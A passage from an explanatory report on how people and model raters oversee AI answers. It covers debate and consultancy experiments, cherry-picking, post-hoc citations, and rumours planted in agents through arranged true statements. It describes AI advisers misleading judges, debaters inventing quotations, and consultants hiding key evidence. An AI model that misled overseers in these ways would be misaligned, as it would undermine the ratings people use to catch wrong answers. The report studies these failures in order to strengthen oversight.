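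If the author instead looks at all ten trials and quotes the best two, an effective treatment will almost always produce at least two favourable trials, but a useless one will do so 62% of the time. The same quotations are then 1.6 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't, and the rater's confidence should rise from 50% to about 62%. If the rater learned that the other eight trials were unfavourable, the full set of results would be 4,096 times as likely for a useless treatment as for an effective one.

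### When silence gives an author away

The economist Paul Milgrom gave the classic argument for why someone who can hide evidence, but can't fake it, may reveal it anyway in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose a seller has a test result between 1 and 10, and buyers know the result exists. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume an average result of 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or higher would gain by showing theirs. Buyers would then assume that the remaining sellers had results between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by showing theirs, and buyers can treat silence as a 1.

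The argument works only if buyers know that the evidence exists and that the seller has it, and are suspicious when they don't see it. A person rating an AI answer usually doesn't know how many trials there are or whether the model found them, so an omission may be innocent and the rater can't hold it against the answer. A protocol can change this by requiring the answer to state how many relevant trials the model found, and checking that number against the search log or a trial registry. If the registry lists ten trials and the answer quotes two, the rater knows to ask about the other eight.

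In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and John Roberts showed that when several people can supply evidence and their interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive decision-maker can reach the right decision, because someone gains by revealing whatever another person hides. Competition alone doesn't guarantee this, since two companies selling the same useless syrup would both keep quiet about the failed trials. Debate uses the same idea by giving an opponent a reason to expose what an adviser leaves out.

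If there is no opponent, a protocol can require someone other than the answer's author to search for contrary evidence. The search terms should state the opposite conclusion, such as "Tolmer syrup no effect", because a search for benefits will mostly find benefits. Even a poor search can work. If eight of the ten trials were unfavourable and the search had a 30% chance of finding each of those eight, it would find at least one 94% of the time. This assumes that the search finds or misses each trial independently. But if the manufacturer never published the failed trials, no search will find them.

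### Raters who see both sides and pick one

Finding contrary evidence helps only if it changes the rating. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether language models acting as raters take such evidence into account. It used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset with four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough evidence. The dataset labels 150 of these claims "conflicting". Each model received the evidence the annotators had collected, including both sides of the conflict, so a poor search can't explain its errors.

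One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

The table covers four newer models that Xu tested individually. The middle columns give the share of conflicting claims for which each model ruled for one side. The last column covers the condition in which the model had to list the evidence for and against before giving its verdict, and gives the share of one-sided verdicts for which that list included opposing evidence.

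| Model | Detailed instructions | Neutral instructions | Evidence listed first | Own list had opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

The detailed instructions explained when to use "conflicting", told the models not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted" and included three worked examples. The neutral instructions only briefly described the four verdicts. Good instructions therefore prevented many of the errors, but far from all.

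Listing the evidence first reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but it also wrongly labelled 11 more clear-cut claims "conflicting", which raised the share mislabelled this way from 9% to 20%. Much of its apparent gain therefore came from using the label more freely.

These rates measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, which are uncertain. In a trial review of 20 claims, one person judged three to be genuinely conflicting and another judged two, but they picked none of the same claims. Xu therefore doesn't claim to know how often the models were wrong. The models also gave definite verdicts at broadly similar rates on claims with too little evidence, so the problem isn't specific to conflicting evidence.

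Majority voting can hide the fact that one rater detected the conflict. The panel ruled for one side on 18.7% of the conflicting claims. In 13 of the 27 such cases with a full set of votes, two models outvoted a third that had chosen neither side. Letting one such vote block a one-sided verdict lowers that error rate to 10%, but it also lowers accuracy on clear-cut claims from 78% to 67%. Sending these cases to a person instead of changing the verdict automatically could avoid some of that loss.

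### True statements that suggest an unsupported conclusion

An answer can also mislead by how it combines genuine evidence. During the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death. An AI agent concluded that he was the first victim, although none of the posts gave the order of the deaths.

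*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours about six news events. The models read true statements that the researchers had arranged to suggest each rumour without stating it. Twelve of the models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% after a majority vote or after another model had reviewed the agents' reports. When several agents make the same inference from the same statements, their agreement adds no new evidence.

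*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that models specialised for reasoning were more susceptible. The two papers use the same dataset and report almost identical averages, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Both studied AI agents, so they don't show how often people would make these mistakes. They also measured whether the agents accepted conclusions that the posts didn't establish, which aren't necessarily false.

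A strict support check should reject these conclusions, but only if the rater applies it to the connection between the facts as well as to each fact. For "Merabet was the first victim", the evidence has to establish "first". Hu, He and colleagues tested a monitor that warned models when no single post directly supported the conclusion. The monitor raised the accuracy of the models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. The same rule would also flag sound inferences that need two sources, such as working out someone's age from a birth date and a release date, so the rater should treat the warning as a reason to examine the inference.

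Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue formally that a debater can win honestly, with a correct verdict, and still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their example, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. A rater should credit the claim about safety but treat neglected maintenance as an unproven cause.

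### Citations added after the answer

Readers tend to assume that a model got its answer from the source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used the source to produce it. A citation is correct but not faithful, for example, when a model knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes that down and then looks for a document that agrees.

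They tested this on Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents. After the model answered a question, they copied a few words of its answer into another document and asked again. If the model had relied on the original source, the added words shouldn't have affected its citation. When they added the words to a relevant document that the model hadn't cited before, it cited that document 57% of the time. When they added them to a random document, it cited that document 12% of the time.

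Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article was still available.

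The citation moved like this for 2.9% to 14.8% of claims, depending on the dataset. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, but Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the copied words, which is one reason not to compare the rates directly. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and the agents' citations were no more faithful.

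Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document. They don't prove that the original answer came from memory, because adding text may also change how the model reads the documents. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A correct citation is useful to someone rating a single claim even if the model added it after writing the claim, because the source still supports it. But a model that chooses an answer and then searches for support is more likely to overlook contrary evidence. GopherCite's template puts the claim before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues say that they did not try to ensure that the quotation reflected the model's reasons.

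A rater can't tell from the finished answer whether it came from the cited document, but a developer can test this by changing the relevant fact in the document and asking the question again. If the model gives the same answer and still cites the altered document, the citation doesn't show where the answer came from.

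## Letting an opponent answer with verified quotations

In a debate, the opponent is responsible for finding evidence that an answer leaves out. Software still checks that each side's quotations are real, and the judge chooses between two cases instead of rating one. Most experiments use the hidden-passage task, where the judge is in much the same position as a rater who has no time to open the sources.

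Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. A consultant's quotations go through the same check as a debater's, so the comparison gives an idea of what an opponent adds when software already checks for fabricated quotations.

### The protocol turn by turn

Most later studies adapted the version that Michael and colleagues used, which runs as follows:

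1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and states how likely each is to be right.
2. Each debater receives one answer to defend, at random. Both write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge sees the two statements together, once both are finished. A debater defending the wrong answer often takes longer, and the delay would give them away.
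4. The judge writes a comment or question, updates the probabilities, and either ends the debate or pays to continue.
5. The debaters reply in turn, and the protocol returns to step 4.

A debater's turn can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations from the story. The judge's screen highlights the quotations in yellow and lists them in the order they appear in the story. A consultant gets twice these limits, 1,500 characters including 500 of quotations, so that the judge can see as much text per round as in a debate.

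The judge pays to continue in points. The final score is

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives both answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who stops immediately at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so false confidence is expensive. The charge for each extra round is there because debaters with unlimited rounds could eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would no longer need them.

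Each debater's score is $\log_2$ of the probability that the judge assigns to their answer. Debaters are not penalized for length, because a length penalty would let a debater who expected to lose give up fewer points by arguing badly and ending the debate sooner.

### Human debaters and human judges

Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from its debate team, served as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories, and Michael and colleagues chose ones that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the text. In some sessions, GPT-4 was the debater or consultant, always with a human judge.

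| Session | Number | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Characters of new quotation per round | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

With human advisers, adding an opponent raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the consultancies, which had no opponent, started about four months after the debates with a partly different group of debaters.

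Human consultants quoted more verified text than debaters did. By the end of a session, the judge had seen 5.8% of the story in an average consultancy and 3.5% in an average debate. Judges still made more mistakes in consultancy, and consultants defending the wrong answer persuaded them 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judges were on the lookout for this kind of cherry-picking. They knew that the consultant had a 50% chance of being wrong, and they could ask as many questions as they wanted if they accepted the penalty for asking more.

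In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the debater with the correct answer failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a verdict can have several causes, and they are rough because there were only about 25 wrong verdicts of each kind.

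With GPT-4 as the adviser, the opponent made no detectable difference. GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new text as people did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations. GPT-4 consultants were also unconvincing when they defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, and only 74% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer. An opponent can't add much when judges can already tell from the adviser's case that the answer is wrong.

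Human debate was also the only arrangement in which the average judge scored better than −1. In the other three, judges would have done better on average by assigning each answer a 50% probability and ending the session. They were right more often than chance, but they lost points through misplaced confidence and extra rounds.

### The same task with stronger AI debaters

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* repeated the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo, and this time the opponent helped. Each debate had three rounds and a limit of 900 words in total, and both sides wrote at the same time in each round. For each turn, the debater model wrote 16 arguments, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

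| What the judge had | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |

The researchers paid 21 people to judge the debates, selecting them for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. In the main test, they made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Accuracy was the same whether the judge could comment between rounds or only read the finished transcript.

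The second row matters most for anyone who plans to rely on quotation checks alone. The software also checked the consultant's quotations, yet model judges did only 6 points better with a consultant than with nothing, while human judges did 18 points better. Adding an opponent improved the models' results by another 22 points and the people's by another 10. Developers can afford only model raters in bulk, and in this experiment a single adviser misled them far more easily than it misled people.

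Judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and the researchers read all 161 of these transcripts. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't extract the key evidence. The researchers add that when no contrary evidence appears, the judge has great difficulty telling whether the consultant is honest or hiding it.

In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often the story contained a sentence that settled the question, but the debater left it out or repeated an old quotation instead. In 26%, the debater hadn't properly answered its opponent, and in 26%, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations.

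An opponent therefore exposes cherry-picking only if it finds the missing passage. These debaters could read the whole story, which was about 7,000 tokens long. A debater who has to search the web for contrary evidence will presumably miss more of it.

### What judges did with the verification tags

Judges in this study were told to trust only quotations that the software had tagged as verified. Language-model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway, so the researchers revised the instructions to make this rarer.

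The debaters also saw the tags in the next round and were told to point out when the other side offered no direct quotations. This gives a careless judge a second warning, but it is a poor use of an opponent. Each sentence a debater uses to say that a quotation is unverified is one they can't use to bring up missing evidence.

Inventing quotations seems to have been a losing strategy anyway. The more persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to make quotations up. When the researchers surveyed their human judges partway through the project, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

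### Quotations without the arguments

Judges may rely mostly on quotations, so the same researchers tested what the surrounding arguments add, using GPT-4-Turbo as both adviser and judge.

| What advisers could give the judge | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Arguments only, with no verified quotations | Lowest |
| Quotations and arguments, as in the main experiments | Middle |
| Quotations only, with no words of their own | Highest, by a wide margin |

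The order was the same in debate and in consultancy. The researchers think free argument helps whoever is defending the wrong answer, because it makes lying easier. An adviser limited to quotations has to find support in the story, which usually contains more support for the correct answer. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read. They didn't test the quotations-only version with human judges, so it may not help people as much.

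A question from the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues shows how argument can help the wrong side. It asked for the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying some people off. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship explains that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The line directly supports the correct answer, but it supports the wrong one only when combined with the writer's argument that people who want captives unharmed are probably bounty hunters.

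The writer on the other side objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that a word is absent from a story. But in a debate, if the story did mention them, the opponent could refute the objection by quoting the line. If a competent opponent offers no such quotation in the next round, the judge has some evidence that the objection is correct.

The earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues are consistent with the quotations-only result. In their single-turn study, judges could also skim the story for 90 seconds. The figures below are ranges because the researchers split the questions by how they had chosen the wrong answer option.

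| What judges saw, apart from the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Excerpts chosen by a writer for each side | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| The excerpts with each writer's argument | 67.7% to 71.7% |

The excerpts helped judges, but adding arguments to them didn't help further. In the two-turn study, a second set of writers attacked the first set's arguments, and judges could answer or abstain. Judges who saw only excerpts were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. They were also wrong about 3 percentage points more often than judges with excerpts alone, though these differences weren't statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, between 13% and 14% of answers were wrong, with or without arguments.

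### Why the debate studies seem to disagree

Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate didn't help, while Michael and colleagues concluded that it did. Michael and colleagues list several differences between the two studies' designs. Their judges could never look at the story, so they had to rely on what the debaters gave them. Their debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge remained unconvinced, whereas those in the earlier study faced at most one rebuttal. Their judges could also ask questions.

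The comparisons also differed, with Parrish and colleagues testing excerpts with arguments against excerpts alone, and Michael and colleagues testing two opposing advisers against one. A second adviser can help by supplying missing quotations, even if the prose around them has no effect or does harm. In the GPT-4-Turbo experiments, an opponent helped and arguments hurt, which fits this explanation.

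If that is right, a developer should be wary of letting debaters write at length. The developer could first show the judge only the two sets of quotations and record a verdict, then show the arguments and record a second one. On questions with known answers, the developer can check which verdicts are more accurate and decide whether to keep the arguments.

The number of quotations needs a limit too. In the single-turn study, each additional excerpt made judges 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose that side's answer, or 4.2 points when they also saw the arguments. Every ten extra words of argument added about 1.2 points. Both sides should therefore have the same limits.

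### How much the reply itself contributes

In a debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge sees evidence for both answers and each side can respond to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used intermediate arrangements to separate these two differences. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to argue about the same kind of stories. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on earlier human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing with whoever was speaking.

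| Arrangement | What the judge does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Reads one adviser | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Rates an adviser for each answer separately, and software averages the ratings | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Reads an adviser for each answer side by side, neither of whom has seen the other's case | 75% |
| Debate | Reads two advisers who can reply to each other | 77% |

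Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, but double consultancy, where the consultants don't reply to each other, also beat it by 7. Even the remaining 2 points may not come from the replies, because the debaters and consultants had different training. Arnesen and colleagues also found that judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates.

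One of their transcripts suggests why the replies did so little. Two debaters disagreed about why a family in a story is travelling together. One said the family wanted to colonise planets and quoted a character's hopes of founding a community. The other said the family wanted money and quoted the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he had made. In the second round, each accused the other of misinterpreting its quotation. These accusations offset each other, so the judge was left comparing the quotations again.

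Other experiments with model judges had similar results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found no significant difference between one round and three, or between debaters writing at the same time and taking turns. In the GPT-4-Turbo experiments, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

A second model seems able to provide most of the measured benefit by arguing for the opposite conclusion with its own verified quotations, if the rater reads the two cases side by side. This is convenient for a rating protocol because it requires one extra piece of writing and no back-and-forth between the models.

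Replies may still matter with better debaters. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding the flaw in an opponent's case. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who had stopped before hearing any reply. But the study had no one-round version for comparison, so its results can't show how much the replies helped.

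Training against an opponent also changed what the advisers learned. After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before, and judge accuracy had risen by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent did not improve judge accuracy. After training, the consultants quoted 70% less (a barely significant drop), and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first.

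### Judges who could manage without the debaters

In the hidden-passage task, the judge's only disadvantage is not having read the story. The debaters have read it, but they don't need to reason any better than the judge. A rater of real answers may instead have access to every source but be unable to follow the mathematics in them.

The task also suits quotations unusually well. Whatever the story says is true by definition, so judges don't have to assess whether the source is reliable. All the evidence is in one text, which both debaters have. Judges also usually start without an opinion. In the study by Michael and colleagues, they began 91% of debates by assigning each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Success on this task shows that an opponent can help with cherry-picking and misreading, but not that one can help with unreliable sources or with readers who have already made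 up their minds.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested a wider range of tasks. It had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue both sides of questions from nine tasks and used four models as judges, three of them weaker than the debaters. In three of the tasks, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and a tool checked their quotations from it. Most of the others, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, had no hidden text, so the judge could answer the question alone.

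Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all kinds of task. Against a judge working alone, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden text | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

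In the hidden-text tasks, all four judges did best when they read the article themselves, without debaters. Even the weakest judge did better with the article than with two stronger models quoting it. The protocol should let raters read the source if they have time, and use debate only when the source is too long.

The GPT-4-Turbo study had the same problem before it switched to stories. It first had GPT-4 debate questions from ten standard tests, with another copy of GPT-4 as the judge. On every test except TruthfulQA, the judge was less accurate with debate than when it simply answered the question. Using a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters didn't help either. On very hard science questions, the debaters lacked the knowledge to make a persuasive case for any answer.

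They defended hiding the passage on the grounds that it forces the judge to use the debate. A judge who knows the subject can ignore the transcript, and then the experiment reveals little about debate. They also suspected that weaker models were too poor at weighing arguments, and recommended trying again with the next generation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* adds that a model's failure to improve by debating a copy of itself is less relevant to supervision, where the debaters would be stronger than the judge.

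This defence is only partly convincing, because that paper did test weaker judges with stronger debaters, and the gain was small or absent without a hidden text. Arnesen and colleagues cite another test in which GPT-3.5 successfully supervised stronger debaters on knowledge questions, so there may be a modest effect when the gap in ability is right. The GPT-4-Turbo study limits its conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater could invent a whole story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

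### Advisers who choose their own answer

Consultancy is a harsh comparison because it makes the system argue for the wrong answer half the time, which no developer would deliberately do. A real system usually argues for the answer it would give on its own. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also reports results for this case, using only the sessions in which the adviser defended the answer the same model would have given. That answer was correct 88% of the time on the hidden-text tasks.

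When the adviser had no opponent, judges mostly accepted its answer, whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, they were much better at noticing wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones. On the hidden-text tasks, their overall accuracy was lower with an opponent than without.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Out of 100 answers, 88 are correct. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones. With an opponent, it accepts 85% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones.

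| Out of 100 answers | No opponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 | 5 |
| Correct answers rejected | 4 | 13 |
| Verdicts that are right | 87 | 81 |

Adding the opponent prevents four bad acceptances but causes nine bad rejections. A company that shows answers to doctors may still want the opponent, since withholding an answer does less harm than showing a false one. A company that only wants the highest share of correct verdicts would do better to drop the opponent and trust the system, at least while the system is right 88% of the time. The more accurate the system is, the fewer errors an opponent can catch and the more correct answers it can persuade the judge to reject.

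### Settings that affect the verdict

Some of the details in these protocols look minor and turn out to influence who wins.

Model judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position. In the GPT-4-Turbo study, the judge decided every debate twice, with the order of the sides reversed the second time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that randomising the order works nearly as well with half as many judgments, if the aim is an average over many debates. For a verdict on a single answer, judging both orders is safer.

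Model judges also prefer longer arguments, which won more often when debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words. Models often exceeded the length they were asked for, so the researchers rejected any argument outside a fixed range.

Both debaters should have the same instructions. Telling one of them that its answer is wrong makes it more likely to concede, and models trained to be honest already concede fairly often. A concession makes the protocol look very accurate, since the judge will almost always choose correctly after one. Concessions obtained this way are no help on real questions, where nobody knows which debater is wrong. Anyone who tests a debate protocol should count the concessions and report accuracy with those debates excluded.

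If judges decide when to stop the debate, they need a minimum number of rounds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round, and another whenever the judge has just changed sides, so that the losing debater can respond to the judge's new reasoning.

All of these experiments gave the judge two rival answers, but a long report has no rival. The nearest equivalent is to take one claim at a time and have the opponent argue that the evidence doesn't establish it. In a good report the opponent will be wrong about most claims, so the judge should know roughly how often the opponent is right.

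Finally, a developer can raise accuracy by discarding doubtful verdicts or by collecting more verdicts on each question. In the GPT-4-Turbo study, keeping only the human verdicts with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Combining up to six people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. For model judges, taking the majority of three votes removed about a fifth of the errors in debate. In consultancy, extra votes from the model slightly lowered accuracy, because every vote came from the same judge reading the same one-sided evidence.

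## Claims that quotations, links and tests cannot cover

An opponent in a debate can only quote what someone has written down. Many true claims appear in no source, and others follow from a source even though no single sentence establishes them. This caused errors even in the GPT-4-Turbo debates about short stories, a task well suited to quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that the correct answer was hard to show with quotations in 26% of the failed debates. In 14% of them, the answer was only implicit, so reaching it took large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

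Judges got 12% of the debates wrong, so these two causes contributed to errors in roughly 3% and 2% of all debates. The rates are probably higher for questions people ask AI systems, because the researchers used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous.

### Sorting claims by what it takes to check them

Before looking at any evidence, a rater can ask what would settle the claim. The table shows what would settle various claims about the invented Harle Bridge.

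| What the claim needs | Example | What a rater can verify | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single passage | The bridge opened in 1931. | The quotation, and whether it supports the claim | Whether the source is right |
| Several passages joined by inference | The bridge is older than the railway station. | Each date, and the comparison | Whether the sources are right |
| A full search | No inspector has ever found cracks in it. | That none of the available reports mentions cracks | Anything outside those reports |
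| A count | Under 30% of letters about the bridge mention noise. | A full count or a random sample | The exact share, if the rater only has a sample |
| A computation | At current traffic, tolls would pay for the repairs in nine years. | The inputs and the arithmetic | Whether the formula leaves out a cost |
| A forecast | Traffic will double by 2040. | Past figures, and the forecaster's record | The outcome |
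| A value judgement | The council should ban lorries. | The facts behind it | How much each fact should count |
| New reasoning | The rust comes from a design fault that nobody has described. | The facts it uses, and any step that a test or proof can check | The other steps |

Many sentences mix these types. "The bridge is unsafe because inspectors found rust" combines a finding that a quotation can support with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The rater should split such sentences before classifying them.

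Quotations can support claims that join several passages, but GopherCite could give only one quotation per answer. Menick and colleagues list this among its limits, along with the lack of any argument for why the claim follows from the evidence. A protocol can require the answer to state each inference as a separate claim, so that someone rates it. Long chains of inference remain risky, because a rater who judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, will judge every step of a five-step argument correctly only 77% of the time.

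### Claims that something doesn't exist

Menick and colleagues give "No US President was ever an AI researcher" as an example of a claim that a short quotation can't support. The claim follows from accounts of the presidents' careers, but it probably doesn't appear in any of them. Checking it directly requires evidence about all 45 people who have held the office. Only 15 of them were alive at any point after the field got its name in the mid-1950s. The answer would still need 15 quotations, and a short biography might leave out a year of research.

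A rater who finds no evidence about a claim still has to decide how to rate it. *LLMpedia* (2026) has a language model write an encyclopedia from memory, then checks the articles against outside evidence. Its instructions to the checking model allow "refuted" only when the evidence contradicts the claim, and require "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't mention it. According to the paper, a checker without this rule confuses missing evidence with contradicting evidence and labels too many claims false.

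By default, a source's silence should not count as evidence against a claim, but it does count when the source is complete. Benjamin Franklin's absence from a full list of US presidents refutes the claim that he was one. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests language models on a more precise rule, that they may return a certified negative only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. If the evidence is partial, or complete only for another period or group, the answer is "unknown". For example, a full list of a bridge's inspections since 1990 can't show that no inspector ever found cracks, because it leaves out any earlier inspections.

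Software can partly enforce evidence requirements for claims that something did not happen. In *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), a program certifies that an obligation went unfulfilled only if it has a negative finding for every page of the supplied record, so one uncertain page prevents certification. Even then, someone may have fulfilled the obligation without anyone recording it. A rater should therefore credit "none of the 34 inspection reports mentions cracks" but treat "there have never been cracks" as unverified.

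### Short certificates

Claims of absence are hard to prove but can be easy to disprove. One document can prove that a president worked in an AI laboratory, but no single document of that kind can prove that no president did. In the theory of computation, a proof that is short and easy to check is called a certificate, even if it is very hard to find.

Suppose someone claims that a delivery van can visit 30 towns and return home within 1,000 kilometres. The certificate is a route. Anyone can confirm that it includes every town and add up the 30 distances, even if a computer took a week to find it. The opposite claim, that no such route exists, can't be checked by listing every possible route, because there are about 4 × 10³⁰ of them.

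Sometimes the denial also has a short proof. For example, if two of the towns are 600 kilometres apart, every round trip is at least 1,200 kilometres long. But no known method gives a short proof of every true denial of this kind, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

A quotation can show that a source contains a statement, and a failed test can show that a program has a fault. Quotations, links and tests are much worse at showing that nothing in the literature contradicts a claim or that a program has no faults. A protocol that credits only such evidence will therefore favour claims that something exists over claims that it doesn't, whichever is true. This is why GopherCite did so badly on the Red Bull question, where the true answer was a denial, which nobody had published.

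### Asking someone to find a counterexample

A rater who can't verify that something doesn't exist can let an opponent try to disprove the claim, as in the debate about bounty hunters. Menick and colleagues suggest treating the claim as supported if the opponent finds no evidence against it. The opponent needs only one piece of evidence, such as a quotation about a president's research career.

How much the opponent's silence means depends on how good the opponent is at searching. Let $d$ be the rater's doubt before the challenge, meaning the probability that a counterexample exists. Let $f$ be the probability that the challenger finds a counterexample if there is one. If the challenger finds nothing, the remaining doubt is

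$$\frac{d(1-f)}{1-df}$$

A rater who starts with 20% doubt ends up with the following:

| Chance of finding an existing counterexample | Doubt after the challenger finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 30% | 15% |

The rater learns very little from the weakest challenger. Seven such challengers would reduce the doubt to about 2% if they searched independently, but seven copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

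A developer can estimate $f$ by giving the challenger claims that are known to be false. If the challenger finds the counterexample for 45 out of 50, the estimate is 90%. With so few claims, the true rate could be as low as 79%, which would leave a doubt of about 5% instead of 2.4%. The real doubt may be even higher, because counterexamples the developer already knows are probably easier to find than ones the developer doesn't know.

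The challenger's reward should also depend on what it finds. Otherwise, when it reports nothing, it may just have stopped searching early. No challenger can find what its sources don't contain, so the protocol should record which sources it searched.

### Counting and sampling

An opponent can't refute a statistical claim by quoting a counterexample. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Quoting ten articles that contain the word wouldn't show whether the percentage is wrong. They say that such claims require stronger protocols than debate over quotations.

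If a program can open all the articles, it can simply count. The protocol has to define the list of plant articles and require whole-word matches, because a plain search for "foam" would also match the plant name "foamflower".

If opening everything is too slow, a random sample will often do. Suppose that a program draws 200 plant articles at random and 40 of them contain the word. The estimated share $p$ is 20%, and the 95% margin of error is

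$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.055$$

The share is therefore 20%, plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, so the rater can accept "less than 30%". If the true share were 30%, a sample with 40 or fewer hits would occur about once in a thousand tries. The same sample doesn't support "less than 22%". Halving the margin would take four times as many articles.

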